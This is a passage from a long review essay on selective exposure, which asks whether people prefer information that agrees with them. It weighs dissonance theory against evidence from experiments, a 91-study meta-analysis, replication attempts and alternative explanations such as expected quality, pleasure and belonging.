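Surroundings have the same effect. Someone who lives in a Republican town, reads the only local newspaper and works with other Republicans will mostly hear Republican arguments without choosing them over Democratic ones. Repetto (2023) similarly argues in *Attitudes in a Polarized World* that segregation, alongside people's own choices, can help keep their views consistent. De facto selectivity therefore explains why field researchers kept finding one-sided audiences while experimenters, who offered everyone both sides, often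 found no preference.

This explanation may not account for all of the field data. Soley notes that Guido Stempel controlled for education in 1961 by studying equally educated people, and that Sears and Freedman's reviews left out this study and others from the same period. People also choose some of their surroundings. If a man chooses a newspaper because he likes its politics and then reads whatever it prints, his preference has still shaped what he sees, even though he doesn't choose between articles.

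Everyday exposure to arguments can also distort laboratory results. Greenwald and Sakumura observed in 1967, in discussing research on learning, that people have usually encountered more arguments for their own side, so supporting information is also more familiar. People who want to learn something new may pick the opposing article, which could hide a real preference for agreement. But if people are drawn to what is familiar, as Soley thought, an experimenter could mistake that attraction for a preference for agreement.

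### Could any result have counted against the theory?

Defenders of dissonance theory replied that many of the experiments were poor tests of it. Judson Mills argued in 1968 that Freedman and Sears had counted some studies that did not measure selective exposure. Other studies may have created too little dissonance, and if participants felt none, their even-handed reading doesn't count against the theory. Students who pick the type of exam they like best have little to regret, for example, and students who judge a stranger's interview have not committed themselves to much.

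That is a fair criticism of many of the experiments, but it doesn't apply to the men who had just bought new cars. Buying a car is about as costly and irreversible a choice as most people make in a year, and these men still read the advertisements for cars they had turned down. The criticism also doesn't fit Feather's smokers, who had a real habit and were reading about a fatal disease.

Combined with Festinger's curve, though, the reply provides an explanation for every possible result, unless the experimenter knows how much dissonance there was.

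| What people prefer | How dissonance theory can explain it |
|---|---|
| Supporting information | Moderate dissonance |
| Neither | Little dissonance, or they reduced it in some other way |
| Opposing information | Dissonance close to its maximum |

Comparing a high-dissonance group with a low-dissonance group doesn't solve the problem. If the preference for supporting information is stronger in the high group, both groups may be on the rising part of the curve, and if it is weaker, the high group may have passed the peak. An experimenter needs at least three levels of dissonance and has to say in advance where each one lies on the curve. Soley names only four experiments on information that tried to vary the level of dissonance. They are Festinger's card game, its replication, and studies by Leonard Berkowitz in 1965 and Rhine in 1967.

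Angerstein, who was sympathetic to the theory, wrote that researchers cannot measure dissonance directly and have to infer it from people's attempts to reduce it. That inference is circular if the attempt is reading supportive articles, the behavior dissonance is supposed to explain. In the early 1970s Lewis Donohew and his colleagues tried to avoid this problem by recording how well people's skin conducted electricity, which rises with arousal. Soley doubts that this helped, because arousal is not the same as dissonance.

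Canon's experiment shows how hard it can be to infer how much dissonance people felt. His confident debaters had just heard that their answers were right, so they probably felt little dissonance and read the opposing articles because they were useful. But Soley notes that they may have felt more dissonance than the others, since they had a greater stake in being correct.

The prediction could still fail. An experimenter can check whether people who seek opposing information then give up their position, as Festinger expected. If people keep choosing opposing articles and stay just as committed, the top end of the curve can't explain their choices. An experimenter could also vary dissonance in ways Festinger specified beforehand, such as by making the choice close or easy, and include neutral articles to separate seeking from avoiding. The card game came closest to this, because players could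 switch sides and their losses gave a rough measure of dissonance that did not depend on how long they looked at the graph.

Few researchers followed that example. Theorists instead revised the definition of dissonance, and Greenwald and Ronis (1978) argued in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance* that the newer versions no longer covered some of Festinger's original hypotheses and data. More than forty years later, Zillich and Guenther (2021) complained in *Selective Exposure to Information on the Internet* that studies of online reading had mostly assumed dissonance without examining whether people choose articles they agree with to cope with it.

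## What makes the preference for agreement stronger, weaker or reversed?

After Freedman and Sears's discouraging review, researchers who still believed in selective exposure looked for the conditions that produce it. The German social psychologist Dieter Frey ran many of the new experiments. In the mid-1980s he and John Cotton each reviewed the evidence and concluded that it supported Festinger when people had chosen freely and felt committed to their choice. A 2009 meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues found a moderate preference for agreement on average, with very large differences between experiments.

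### Choosing articles from a list

Most of the newer experiments follow the steps that Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and Frey describe in *Confirmation Bias in Sequential Information Search After Preliminary Decisions* (2001). Participants read about a case and make a decision. The experimenter then gives them a list of further articles, half supporting the decision and half opposing it, with enough detail to show which side each one takes. Participants mark the ones they want to read, and the experimenter counts the marks. They get the articles only after they have finished choosing, and some experiments end before they get any. Researchers call the tendency to pick more supporting than opposing articles the congeniality bias.

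In *Craving Activity and Losing Objectivity*, Hart and Albarracin (2011) used a case much like one of Frey's. Students imagined owning a shop and provisionally decided whether to extend the contract of a manager who had had mixed success. They could then ask for any of twelve statements, supposedly by the manager's co-workers, six for an extension and six against. On average, the control group asked for 2.78 statements that agreed with their decision and 1.82 that opposed it.

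In 1978 Frey and Robert Wicklund tested whether the preference depends on free choice. Their participants wrote out random numbers, a tedious job that some had agreed to do and others had to do. Only those who had agreed preferred articles that supported doing it. This fits the standard version of dissonance theory at the time. But free choice made almost no difference to attitude change in a study by Vaidis and colleagues across 39 laboratories, so the 1978 result needs a large replication. Nobody appears to have published one.

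In one of Frey's experiments from the early 1980s, people decided about a store manager's contract and then had to read supporting articles, opposing articles, both or neither before choosing more. Those who had just read opposing articles showed a stronger preference for support than those who had read supporting ones. Dissonance could explain this, but so could a wish to hear the side they had not just heard, which was also a problem with Adams's experiment on mothers. Frey also varied who gave advice on a financial decision, such as an economics professor or a 15-year-old student. In another experiment, he told people that they had scored 7, 15, 25 or 33 points lower on an intelligence test than they had predicted, and varied what it cost to get information about the test. Hart and colleagues did not analyse cost, so there is no pooled estimate of its effect.

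### One at a time or all at once

Outside the laboratory, people rarely get a complete list of what they could read. They come across one article, decide whether to read it, and later come across another. Jonas and colleagues compared the two situations in Munich. Students made a provisional decision about whether German health insurance should pay for alternative medicine, and could then read any of 16 one-page expert statements, each summarised in two sentences.

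In the first experiment, 18 students saw all 16 summaries together. Another 18 saw them in eight pairs, each with one summary for and one against their decision, and read whatever they had picked before seeing the next pair. In the second experiment, 60 students saw the summaries either on one sheet or one at a time.

| How students saw the summaries | Supporting articles chosen | Opposing articles chosen | Difference |
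|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: all together | 3.17 | 2.39 | 0.78 |
| Experiment 1: in pairs | 5.28 | 2.94 | 2.33 |
| Experiment 2: all together | 3.37 | 2.33 | 1.03 |
| Experiment 2: singly | 5.57 | 2.80 | 2.77 |

The second experiment also varied whether students read each article as soon as they chose it or only after they had finished choosing. This had no reliable effect, so the difference seems to come from how the summaries were presented. Jonas and colleagues argue from two further experiments that seeing summaries one after another keeps people's attention on their decision and makes them more committed to it. The team found the difference again in *Konfirmatorische Informationssuche bei simultaner vs. sequentieller Informationsvorgabe* (2001).

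In both experiments, the increase came entirely from requests for supporting articles. Students who saw the summaries in sequence also asked for slightly more opposing articles than the others did. If dissonance caused this, it led people to seek agreement but not to avoid disagreement.

The topic is also a problem, because nearly everyone wanted insurance to cover alternative medicine, so the supporting articles were nearly always the ones that favoured it. Only five students in the first experiment decided against coverage, and they showed almost no preference for their own side. The four who did so in the second experiment chose, on average, 3.5 more articles against their decision than for it, which means that they mostly wanted the same articles as everybody else. Nine people are too few to prove much, but this is what we would expect if the articles in favour of alternative medicine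 were more interesting. Showing the summaries in sequence led students to read more overall, and the extra articles may have been the ones that interested them most.

The number of articles on offer may also matter. In *Selective exposure and information quantity* (2008), Fischer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey report that people choosing from ten pieces of information preferred those that agreed with their decision, while those choosing from only two preferred the one that disagreed. Hart and colleagues likewise found a larger bias in experiments that offered more articles. These findings are hard to reconcile with Jonas's first experiment, where students saw two summaries at a time and strongly preferred agreement. Perhaps they did so because they knew more pairs were coming and could look at the other side later.

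Researchers also disagree about whether the preference changes during a search. Fischer, Lea and colleagues (2011) argue in *The process of selective exposure* that it weakens as people go through a series of articles. Jonas and colleagues looked for such a change in both of their experiments and found no clear pattern.

### The average of 91 studies

Hart and colleagues searched for every study up to February 2008 that let people choose between agreeing and opposing information. They found 67 reports containing 91 studies, and divided the nearly 8,000 participants into 300 groups. They left out experiments that offered only one side, because those couldn't show a bias in what people chose.

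The average effect size was *d* = 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.39), assuming that every study estimates the same true effect. If the true effect varies between studies, which is more realistic here, the average is 0.38 (0.32 to 0.44). *Q*, a standard measure of the spread of results, was 1,355, compared with about 299 expected if only chance made the groups differ. One group in a 1965 experiment by Leonard Berkowitz had a *d* of −1.50, a strong preference for opposing information, while committed smokers in an experiment by Timothy Brock that same year had a *d* of 3.32.

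Some of the studies reported average ratings and others reported how many people chose each article. To combine them, Hart and colleagues converted odds into effect sizes with the formula

*d* = ln(odds) / 1.81

where ln is the natural logarithm and 1.81 is approximately the standard deviation of the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no choices. Working backwards, a *d* of 0.36 corresponds to odds of exp(0.36 × 1.81), or 1.92. If people can have only one article, about 66 in 100 will pick the one that agrees with them, nearly two for every one who picks the other. University of Illinois News Bureau's *Those unsure of own ideas more resistant to views of others* gives the split as 67% to 33%.

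People often misread the figure of 1.92 because many experiments let participants take as many articles as they like. In those experiments, it is the odds of taking an agreeing article divided by the odds of taking an opposing one. For example, the students who decided about Miller asked for 46% of the agreeing statements (odds of 0.86) and 30% of the opposing ones (odds of 0.44). The ratio of these odds is 1.98, close to the average for the whole field, but the students asked for only about three agreeing statements for every two opposing ones.

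The analysis does not settle whether people actively avoid contrary information or simply live among people who agree with them, though the News Bureau also announced that it "puts to rest" that debate. Like the early experiments, most of the studies it covers measured only a relative preference, so they can't separate avoiding contrary information from seeking agreement, and laboratory choices can't show how much people's surroundings affect what they see elsewhere.

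### Values, confidence and quality

Because the results varied so much, Hart and colleagues tested which conditions went with a larger or smaller bias. They grouped most of these conditions under either defence motivation, the wish to protect a position one holds, or accuracy motivation, the wish to reach a correct one. The last column of the table applies their conversion to a choice between one agreeing and one opposing article.

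| Condition | Groups | *d* | Would choose the agreeing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue tied to lasting values | 120 | 0.51 | 72% |
| Issue not tied to them | 180 | 0.24 | 61% |
| Closed-minded people | 6 | 0.69 | 78% |
| Open-minded people | 6 | 0.11 | 55% |
| Low confidence in one's position | 40 | 0.45 | 69% |
| High confidence | 36 | 0.23 | 60% |
| Agreeing information of high quality | 173 | 0.41 | 68% |
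| Agreeing information of low quality | 23 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Agreeing information more useful | 17 | 0.54 | 73% |
| Both sides equally useful | 272 | 0.38 | 67% |
| Opposing information more useful | 11 | −0.39 | 33% |

Issues tied to values include abortion, euthanasia and how to raise children, but not hiring decisions or choices between gifts. The average preference for agreement was 0.46 for political issues and 0.48 for religion and values, but only 0.20 for business decisions, so experiments about managers' contracts probably understate how selective people are about politics. The preference was also stronger when researchers predicted it from people's beliefs (0.53) or attitudes (0.42) than from something they had done or decided (0.29). This fits Soley's reading of the early experiments, although the category of past actions and decisions also includes old habits such as smoking.

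The evidence on commitment supports the theory better. In studies that compared levels of commitment, the average *d* was 0.43 for high commitment, 0.24 for moderate and 0.15 for low. But Hart and colleagues counted very different things as high commitment, including having to justify a decision to an audience, putting in a lot of effort and thinking about one's own death. They also included seeing articles in sequence, reasoning that this increases commitment, which assumes that Jonas's explanation is right.

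The figures for closed-mindedness come from only twelve groups, measured with questionnaires on dogmatism, authoritarianism or the habit of pushing threatening thoughts aside. In a 1979 study by James Olson and Mark Zanna, people with that habit preferred agreeing information (*d* = 0.83), while people without it slightly preferred disagreeing information (−0.21). The difference is large and in the expected direction, but six groups on each side are too few to estimate its size with much confidence.

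Hart and colleagues found that, on average, less confident people preferred agreement more, perhaps because they doubt they could answer a good objection. Earlier reviewers had concluded that confidence made no difference. There are also clear exceptions to the average. Inge Brechan, one of Hart's co-authors, had found a stronger preference among confident people (1.72 and 1.79) than among the less confident (1.07 and 0.99) in both experiments of a 2002 master's thesis. Confidence and commitment also tend to go together in real life, even though they seem to have opposite effects on the preference.

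Hart and colleagues regard the result for quality as evidence of defence motivation, because weak arguments are neither threatening when they oppose one's position nor comforting when they support it. Lowin's voters had behaved this way when they ordered brochures, and he found a similar pattern in a 1969 experiment. But the experiments nearly always made both sides good or both sides bad (the quality ratings for the two sides correlated at 0.96). When every article comes from a teenager or a passer-by, people may have no preference because none of the articles is worth reading.

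Hart and Albarracin had students fill in the missing letters of words before choosing statements about Miller. Those who completed words about action, such as "go" and "engage", chose on average 1.97 more agreeing than opposing statements. The difference was 0.95 after neutral words and zero after words such as "pause" and "still". In a later experiment, writing about an important personal value reduced the effect of the action words. The Harmon-Joneses' account would predict the first result, and Steele's would predict the second. However, each group in the first experiment had only about 40 students, and other psychologists have often failed to replicate effects of seeing such words.

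### When people prefer the other side

Usefulness is the only condition in the table that reversed the preference. Opposing information was more useful when people were preparing for a debate, as in Canon's experiment, or had to write an essay against their own view. In those cases, about two people in three would choose the opposing article. Dissonance theory doesn't explain this large shift, but the figure is an average of only eleven groups.

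Having a stake in the outcome did not have the same effect. In some experiments people could win a prize for a correct decision, and in one they chose between potential dates they would or would not meet. The preference averaged 0.39 when the issue could affect people's own lives and 0.35 when it could not. If wanting to be right made people fairer, the first figure should have been lower than the second. People seem to read the other side when they have a specific use for it, not just because they want to be right.

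Hart and colleagues concluded that the wish to defend one's views influences what people choose more than the wish to be accurate does. Conditions related to defence explained 13% of the variation between groups, and usefulness and personal stakes explained another 7%. But they tested seven conditions for defence and only two for accuracy, and the information on one side was clearly more useful in just 28 of the 300 groups. Researchers who had varied usefulness as often as commitment might have found a different balance, so the comparison reflects the experiments psychologists chose to run and not necessarily how people choose. About four-fifths of the variation remains unexplained, though some of that is chance.

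People may also favour opposing views when they can answer back. *Online interaction turns the congeniality bias into an uncongeniality bias* (2023) describes three preregistered experiments with 320 German students in a discussion forum. The more a comment clashed with a student's attitude, the more likely the student was to reply to it, especially when the forum was friendly to the student's views. Replying differs from choosing what to read, since someone who agrees with a comment often has nothing to add. Still, the results show that people don't always avoid views they dislike.

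### Results that do not fit the theory

Two of the findings go against what researchers expected from dissonance theory. The first is about people who have just heard a good argument against their position. According to the theory, they should feel more dissonance and look harder for support.

| Before choosing, people received | Groups | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly opposing information | 24 | 0.27 |
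| Neither, or equal amounts of both | 257 | 0.38 |
| Mostly supporting information | 19 | 0.16 |

Support for people's existing beliefs reduced their preference for agreeing information, as expected, but a challenge to those beliefs did not clearly increase it. In studies that varied whether beliefs were challenged, the preference averaged 0.27 after a challenge and 0.15 without one. The difference was in the expected direction but was not statistically reliable.

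Individual experiments sometimes show a much clearer effect. Berkowitz's three groups had a *d* of −1.50 with support, −0.85 with moderate dissonance and 1.04 with strong dissonance. Ramon Rhine grouped American voters by the number of contradictions they faced. At the low end, one group had a preference of −0.61 and another 0.35. The preference was between 0.29 and 0.37 for two to four contradictions and 0.86 for five or six. In both experiments the preference was strongest at the highest level of dissonance. Neither showed the downturn in Festinger's curve, though perhaps neither created enough dissonance to reach it.

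Festinger's theory suggests that people should defend a decision more when they can't undo it, and Frey's 1986 review concluded that they do. But Frey relied on two studies, one of which offered only supporting information. In Hart and colleagues' meta-analysis, the preference averaged 0.37 for positions people could still change and 0.36 for those they could not. When they allowed the true effect to vary between studies, the preference was stronger for reversible positions, at 0.47 against 0.32. That difference disappeared once they took the other conditions into account, and the few studies that had varied reversibility directly showed no reliable difference either. Hart and colleagues suggest that being able to change a decision may keep the reasons for changing it in mind and so create more dissonance, but the theory would then be compatible with a difference in either direction.

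It also isn't clear that a provisional preference is enough to produce the bias. *The path or the goal* (2008) treats the bias after provisional decisions as established, citing the Munich experiments. But in the three studies in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, people's earlier preferences had no effect on which information they selected, and they said they had tried to balance positive and negative information.

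### How good is the evidence?

Hart and colleagues' 300 groups averaged about 27 people each, and 84% of the groups were university students. The average preference for agreement was stronger in the 13 groups that were mixed or were neither university nor high-school students (0.66 against 0.35), so relying on students may have made the preference look weaker than it is.

Germany supplied 46% of the groups, almost as many as the United States and Canada together. The average was 0.37 in both places, which is reassuring, but many of the results come from one circle of researchers. Frey wrote or co-wrote the six papers that Hart and colleagues single out for dividing their participants into especially many groups. An error or habit in one team's procedure could therefore affect several of the conditions in the table.

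The check for publication bias was weak. Hart and colleagues plotted each result against the size of its group. If researchers had left small studies with disappointing results unpublished, one side of the plot should have looked empty, and it did not. They also checked that the results followed a normal distribution. Both methods rely on judging a plot by eye, and the true effects vary so much that a gap would be hard to see. Only 15 of the 300 groups came from theses or other unpublished work, and these don't show whether there was bias, because the theses had a very high average effect (1.00) and the other documents a fairly low one (0.28). Nobody appears to have published a new estimate that uses newer statistical methods to correct for publication bias.

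I expect that correcting for unpublished studies would change the estimated effects of these conditions more than the average preference for agreement. Many of the researchers wanted to show that something strengthens or weakens the preference, so they had the most reason to leave a study unpublished when it found no such difference.

Replication attempts suggest the same conclusion. FORRT, an organisation that promotes open and reproducible research, keeps an atlas of attempts to repeat published studies, and three of its entries concern selective exposure.

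| Original claim | Attempts to repeat it |
|---|---|
| The number of articles on offer changes the preference (2008) | One success (2015), one failure (2023) |
| Tired self-control strengthens the preference (2008) | One failure (2015) |
| Threat makes authoritarian people more selective (2005) | One failure (2024) |

The three rows come, in order, from FORRT's entries on *Selective exposure and information quantity*, *Self-regulation and selective exposure* and *Threat, Authoritarianism, and Selective Exposure to Information*. The 2015 attempts were part of *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, which repeated 100 psychology studies and found effects about half as large as the originals. If the average preference were also half as large, *d* would be 0.18, and about 58 people in 100 would choose the agreeing article instead of 66. All of these attempts tested what changes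 the preference, so their failures don't show that the preference itself is absent.

Larger preregistered experiments have begun to appear, but not all of them offer a choice between two sides. Wimmer, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias*, asked people about their attitude to refugees and then let them choose a story or a factual text about migration. Every text was positive about migrants. In the first experiment, with 548 people, those with more negative attitudes tended to avoid the stories, perhaps because they expected a story to be more upsetting than a factual text. The second experiment, with 1,023 people, did not confirm this tendency, but it still appeared when the team combined the two experiments.

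## Can the preference for agreement arise without dissonance?

People could prefer articles they agree with even if they feel no discomfort. They might expect those articles to be better, find them more pleasant, or want to hear from others who share their view. The usual experiment can't distinguish these reasons, because it records which articles people pick but not why. A few researchers have tried to find out why by measuring discomfort, or by changing something that should affect people's choices under one explanation but not another.

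### Picking the best articles

Peter Fischer, Dieter Frey and several colleagues think people mostly want the best information they can get and expect articles they agree with to be better. The woman who bought the hatchback has concluded that it is a good car, so she may suspect that a reviewer who calls it bad was careless. If she can't read everything, she will skip that review.

Fischer, Jonas, Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2005) tested this idea in four experiments. The preference for agreement grew when they limited how many articles people could request, and also when they only hinted that information was scarce and let people take as much as they liked. They concluded from the last two experiments that people were choosing information by its expected quality.

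Suppose the buyer expects to rate the quality of five favourable reviews at 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 out of 10, and five critical ones at 7.5, 6.5, 5.5, 4.5 and 3.5. If she has time for only two, she will choose two favourable ones. If she has time for five, she will choose three favourable and two critical ones, and if she reads all ten she will show no preference. Her opinion of the reviews is the same in each case. But the same would happen if she ranked the reviews by how comforting they were, so the effect of a limit isn't by itself evidence against dissonance.

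Expected quality might also explain why people choosing from ten articles preferred those that agreed with them, while people choosing from two preferred the opposing one. Fischer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey report that neither dissonance nor the difficulty of handling more articles explained the difference. In their view, people with only two articles mainly notice which side each one takes, while people with more look for quality. It isn't obvious why noticing the sides would make the opposing article more attractive, though someone with a single choice may think it fairer to hear the other side. Attempts to replicate the basic finding have had mixed results.

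The Munich experiments by Jonas and colleagues are a problem for this account. If people simply choose articles in order of expected quality, the share that agree with their view should move towards half as they choose more. Students who saw the summaries in pairs chose more articles than those who saw them all together, yet 64% of their choices agreed with their view, compared with 57% in the other group.

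Bardin and colleagues (2018) asked whether judgements of quality also explain what people want to read about their long-standing habits. French adults read short texts about passive smoking, alcohol and electromagnetic waves, rated each text and said whether they wanted to know more. A text denying that passive smoking is harmful averaged 3.5 out of 5 among smokers and 2.9 among non-smokers. The groups differed less over a text warning of the harm, which averaged 3.2 among smokers and 3.5 among non-smokers. How far these ratings explained people's wish to read more depended on the topic and on how new the information seemed. The study included only 22 smokers, so it provides little evidence about any one topic.

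A low opinion of opposing articles may also result from dissonance. Festinger expected people to deny the validity of unwelcome information, and a buyer who decides that the critics are careless removes the conflict between their criticism and the purchase. To show that expected quality can explain the preference for agreement without dissonance, researchers need cases where people rate opposing articles poorly without having felt uncomfortable.

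*Selective exposure and decision framing* (Fischer, Jonas and colleagues, 2008) comes closer to this. In three studies, people more strongly preferred information that agreed with their decision when the options had been described as gains rather than losses. For example, the same plan can be described by the jobs it would save or the jobs it would lose. Decisions about gains felt easier and left people more certain, and greater certainty went with a stronger preference. Dissonance theory would usually predict the reverse, since an easy decision leaves less to regret. The results fit better with the idea that people choose the information they expect to be of higher quality, because someone who is sure of her decision has more reason to think that articles against it are wrong.

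Hart and Albarracin found something similar when 70 students decided whether universities should ban hate speech. Words about action made the students feel more strongly about their decision than words about inaction, and this partly explained why action words also increased their preference for agreement. But Hart and colleagues found a stronger preference among less confident people, so certainty may matter in these experiments only as a sign of commitment.

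### Testing a hunch

People may also look for evidence that fits their beliefs because of how they test ideas. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but many people guessed that the numbers had to go up by two, proposed sets such as 8, 10, 12, and grew confident as each one fitted.

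Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that this method, which they called a positive test strategy, differs from avoiding refutation. People who use it check cases where their hypothesis predicts a "yes", but the answer could still be "no". If Wason's rule had been even numbers going up by two, anyone who guessed "numbers going up by two" and tried 3, 5, 7 would have found out at once that the guess was wrong.

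A positive test can even be the best way to find a mistake. Suppose a buyer thinks cars with turbo engines are unreliable. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have turbo engines, and 60 of those are unreliable. Of the other 900, 40 are unreliable. If she looks up a turbo model at random, she has a 40% chance of finding a reliable one, which contradicts her idea. If she looks up a model without a turbo, she has only about a 4% chance of finding an unreliable one.

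Positive testing explains one-sided questions better than it explains the standard experiments. Someone who believes that self-driving cars are safe might search for "self-driving cars safety record" and find bad news. But in most experiments on selective exposure, the titles or summaries already show which side each article takes, so choosing a supportive article is hardly a test of one's decision. Positive testing also requires only a favourite hypothesis, so it should produce one-sided searches even before people decide. In *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, people's early preferences had no such effect.

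### Pleasure and the value of a belief

People may also choose information because they expect it to make them feel good. Jiwa, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, tested this with lotteries, so that participants had no existing opinion to defend. In each round, participants had an even chance of winning 20 Australian cents but did not learn the result. After watching two computer-generated "psychics" predict five other lotteries, they could see one psychic's prediction for their own. The psychics differed in how accurate they were and how often they predicted wins.

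The 158 participants cared most about accuracy. When the two psychics were equally accurate, participants tended to pick the one who predicted more wins, and some picked that one even when the other was more accurate. Those who saw more predictions of a win believed they had won more often and were more confident in that belief. In a second experiment, different participants found psychics who had predicted many wins in the examples no more believable than others, so expected quality doesn't explain why people chose them.

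This is good evidence that people seek pleasant information without needing to resolve an inconsistency. To apply it to political articles, we also have to assume that agreement is pleasant, which seems likely but is not always true. A person who believes the economy is about to collapse may find evidence for this both convincing and depressing.

In standard economic theory, information is valuable because it helps people make better decisions, so a person acting alone should never turn down free information. In 2017, the economists Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein reviewed evidence that people often turn it down, and argued more generally that beliefs can have value in themselves. They counted avoidance as active only if people know that the information exists and would avoid it even if it were free.

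Suppose the car buyer is 80% sure that her gearbox is sound. Let *p* be that probability and let the pleasure she gets from her belief be 10√*p*, which rises more slowly as *p* increases. Her pleasure is now about 8.9. A free inspection would raise it to 10 if the gearbox is sound and lower it to 0 if it is not, for an average of (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 8. She will refuse the inspection unless being able to act on the result is worth at least 0.9 to her. If her pleasure rose in a straight line with *p*, the two figures would be equal and she would have no reason to refuse.

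The calculation explains why she might avoid a fair inspection, but not why she would read the manufacturer's brochure. If she knows that a brochure will always praise the car, its praise should not make her any more confident. People can take comfort from a biased source only if they don't discount its bias enough. Jiwa's participants seem to have made this mistake, since they believed they had won more often after consulting psychics who were inclined to predict wins.

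This account is compatible with dissonance theory. *Political ideology, emotion response, and confirmation bias* (2025) combines the two, arguing that opposing views cause dissonance and that avoiding those views can be a rational way to prevent bad feelings. The economists' account doesn't specify the source of the bad feeling, which Festinger attributed to inconsistency.

### Wanting company

In *Miserable But Validated*, a doctoral thesis from Queen's University in Canada, Hillman (2024) asked participants to choose between pairs of articles, one unpleasant but in line with their beliefs and the other pleasant but contrary to them. Participants, especially those with more extreme beliefs, tended to choose the unpleasant article that agreed with them, even though they expected it to put them in a worse mood. These choices suggest that people wanted something other than to feel good in the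 next few minutes.

Hillman thinks that people want confirmation from others and a sense of belonging. The preference for agreement was stronger when people learned that most others disagreed with them than when they learned that most agreed. It was also stronger after a computer ball-tossing game in which the other players left them out. Dissonance theory can explain the effect of disagreement, because other people's opinions bear directly on whether one is right. It explains the effect of the game less easily, because the game had nothing to do with those beliefs. Steele's self-affirmation theory could explain that effect if being left out lowered people's self-respect, so the result doesn't show that belonging is a separate motive.

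Mills and Ross found nearly the opposite in a 1964 experiment, where students who thought most people agreed with them wanted more support. But the topic was neutral, and perhaps people look for allies only when they care about the issue. There is little other evidence on this. Hart and colleagues left the wish for good relations with others out of their meta-analysis because too few suitable experiments had tested it.

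### Did anyone feel uncomfortable?

The most direct test of dissonance is to ask people how they feel. Metzger, Hartsell and Flanagin (2015), in *Cognitive Dissonance or Credibility?*, showed each of 2,146 American adults a story about same-sex marriage or funding for Planned Parenthood on a page from one news site, such as Fox News, NPR, CNN or a political blog. Participants then rated their discomfort, the site's credibility, and how likely they were to choose it over another source in future. These are the averages for people who identified with a party on the left or right.

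| Rating (1 to 5) | Opposing site | Balanced site | Agreeing site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort | 2.92 | 2.58 | 2.36 |
| Credibility | 2.31 | 3.14 | 3.05 |
| Likely to choose it | 1.70 | 2.34 | 2.52 |

Metzger and colleagues concluded that the results refute the dissonance explanation. People felt less discomfort with sites that matched their views than with balanced ones, but they were not reliably more likely to choose the matching sites and found both kinds about equally credible. Discomfort was also fairly low across all the sites.

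The averages support the credibility explanation less clearly than this suggests. On future choice, balanced sites scored 78% of the way from opposing sites to agreeing ones. The figure was 61% for discomfort and 112% for credibility, so the result for choice is closer to the one for discomfort. The discomfort scale is also doubtful, because it included reverse-scored statements such as "I like this news source" and so partly measured dislike.

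The team also excluded anyone who misjudged a site's political leaning, and the discomfort analysis covered only about 690 of the 1,500 people who identified with a side. This rule would have excluded a conservative who considers Fox News neutral, although such people probably rate their own side's news as most credible. Participants also didn't choose what to read, so the study measured their intentions after exposure rather than their choices.

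Zillich and Guenther describe a 2019 experiment by Tsang in which people read a blog post that clashed with their views. Those who felt angry, frustrated or irritated were no keener than others to find supporting arguments, but they were more likely to intend to avoid opposing ones. If that result holds, this discomfort may explain why people avoid opposing arguments, while something else explains why they seek agreement.

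In 2018, Zillich and Guenther had 98 students in Jena, Germany, read an article for or against self-driving cars while a webcam recorded how often they blinked, which some researchers take as a sign of unpleasant feelings. The students reported their mood and then had five minutes to search the web while a device tracked their eyes. Those who disagreed more with the article did not blink more or feel worse, and neither blinking nor discomfort predicted what they looked for. About 94% of their search terms and 87% of the results they looked at were neutral.

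Average discomfort was only 1.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the study couldn't show what uncomfortable people do. It does show that students with mild opinions can search the web without much sign of bias, and it doesn't support the idea that they test their opinions with one-sided search terms.

Fischer, Frey and colleagues (2008), in *The Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, report results that better support discomfort as an explanation. In four of their studies, people who had used up some of their self-control on another task found opposing information more unpleasant, and this seemed to explain their greater preference for agreement. But a 2015 attempt to replicate the effect of reduced self-control failed. Even if the effect is real, people might find opposing information unpleasant simply because it is bad news.

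### Changing the discomfort

Experimenters can't establish what causes a choice from ratings alone, so they also need to change the discomfort. In Zanna and Cooper's *Dissonance and the pill*, students who could blame a pill for their tension hardly changed their attitudes. The same method would work well here. People would freely make a difficult decision, take an inactive pill that they expected to make them tense, and then choose among supporting, opposing and neutral articles. If tension from the decision drives the preference for supporting articles, blaming the pill should weaken that preference. If people just expect supporting articles to be better, the pill should make no difference. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

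Hart and Albarracin tried affirmation in their third experiment. After deciding on the shop manager's contract, 82 students wrote about a value and then completed words about action or inaction. Half wrote about the value they cherished most, and the others wrote about why someone else might care about the value they cherished least.

| Words completed | Extra agreeing statements, no affirmation | Extra agreeing statements, after affirmation |
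|---|---|---|
| About action | 2.63 | 0.00 |
| About inaction | 0.42 | 0.52 |

Affirmation removed the preference for agreement after action words. It made no difference after inaction words, when there was little preference to begin with. Positive testing gives no reason to expect this pattern. Expected quality could explain it only if affirmed people judge opposing arguments more fairly, and Hart and Albarracin say earlier research has found that they do. Each group had only about 20 students, and no group completed neutral words, so it isn't clear whether affirmation would weaken the preference in ordinary circumstances.

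Affirmation also reduces information avoidance where there is no obvious inconsistency. *Reducing Information Avoidance Through Affirmation* describes three studies in which people used an online calculator to estimate their risk of a fictitious disease and could then decline to see the result. Affirming their self-worth made them less likely to decline. They had not made a decision or defended an opinion about the disease, so the threat of a bad result seems to have been enough to cause avoidance. Affirmation can therefore help to show that people are protecting themselves, but not that the threat is dissonance.

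Comparing free with assigned decisions has a similar weakness. In Frey and Wicklund's experiment, only people who had agreed to do a tedious job preferred articles in its favour, which Fischer, Frey and colleagues cite as evidence for dissonance. But people who agree to a job may already think it worthwhile, or may infer from agreeing that it is, and so expect articles in its favour to be better, while people who have to do it have no such reason. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask people how good they expected the articles to be as well as how uncomfortable they felt.

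### What each explanation leaves out

None of these explanations accounts for all the conditions that are known to change the preference.

| Explanation | Fits well with | Has trouble with |
|---|---|---|
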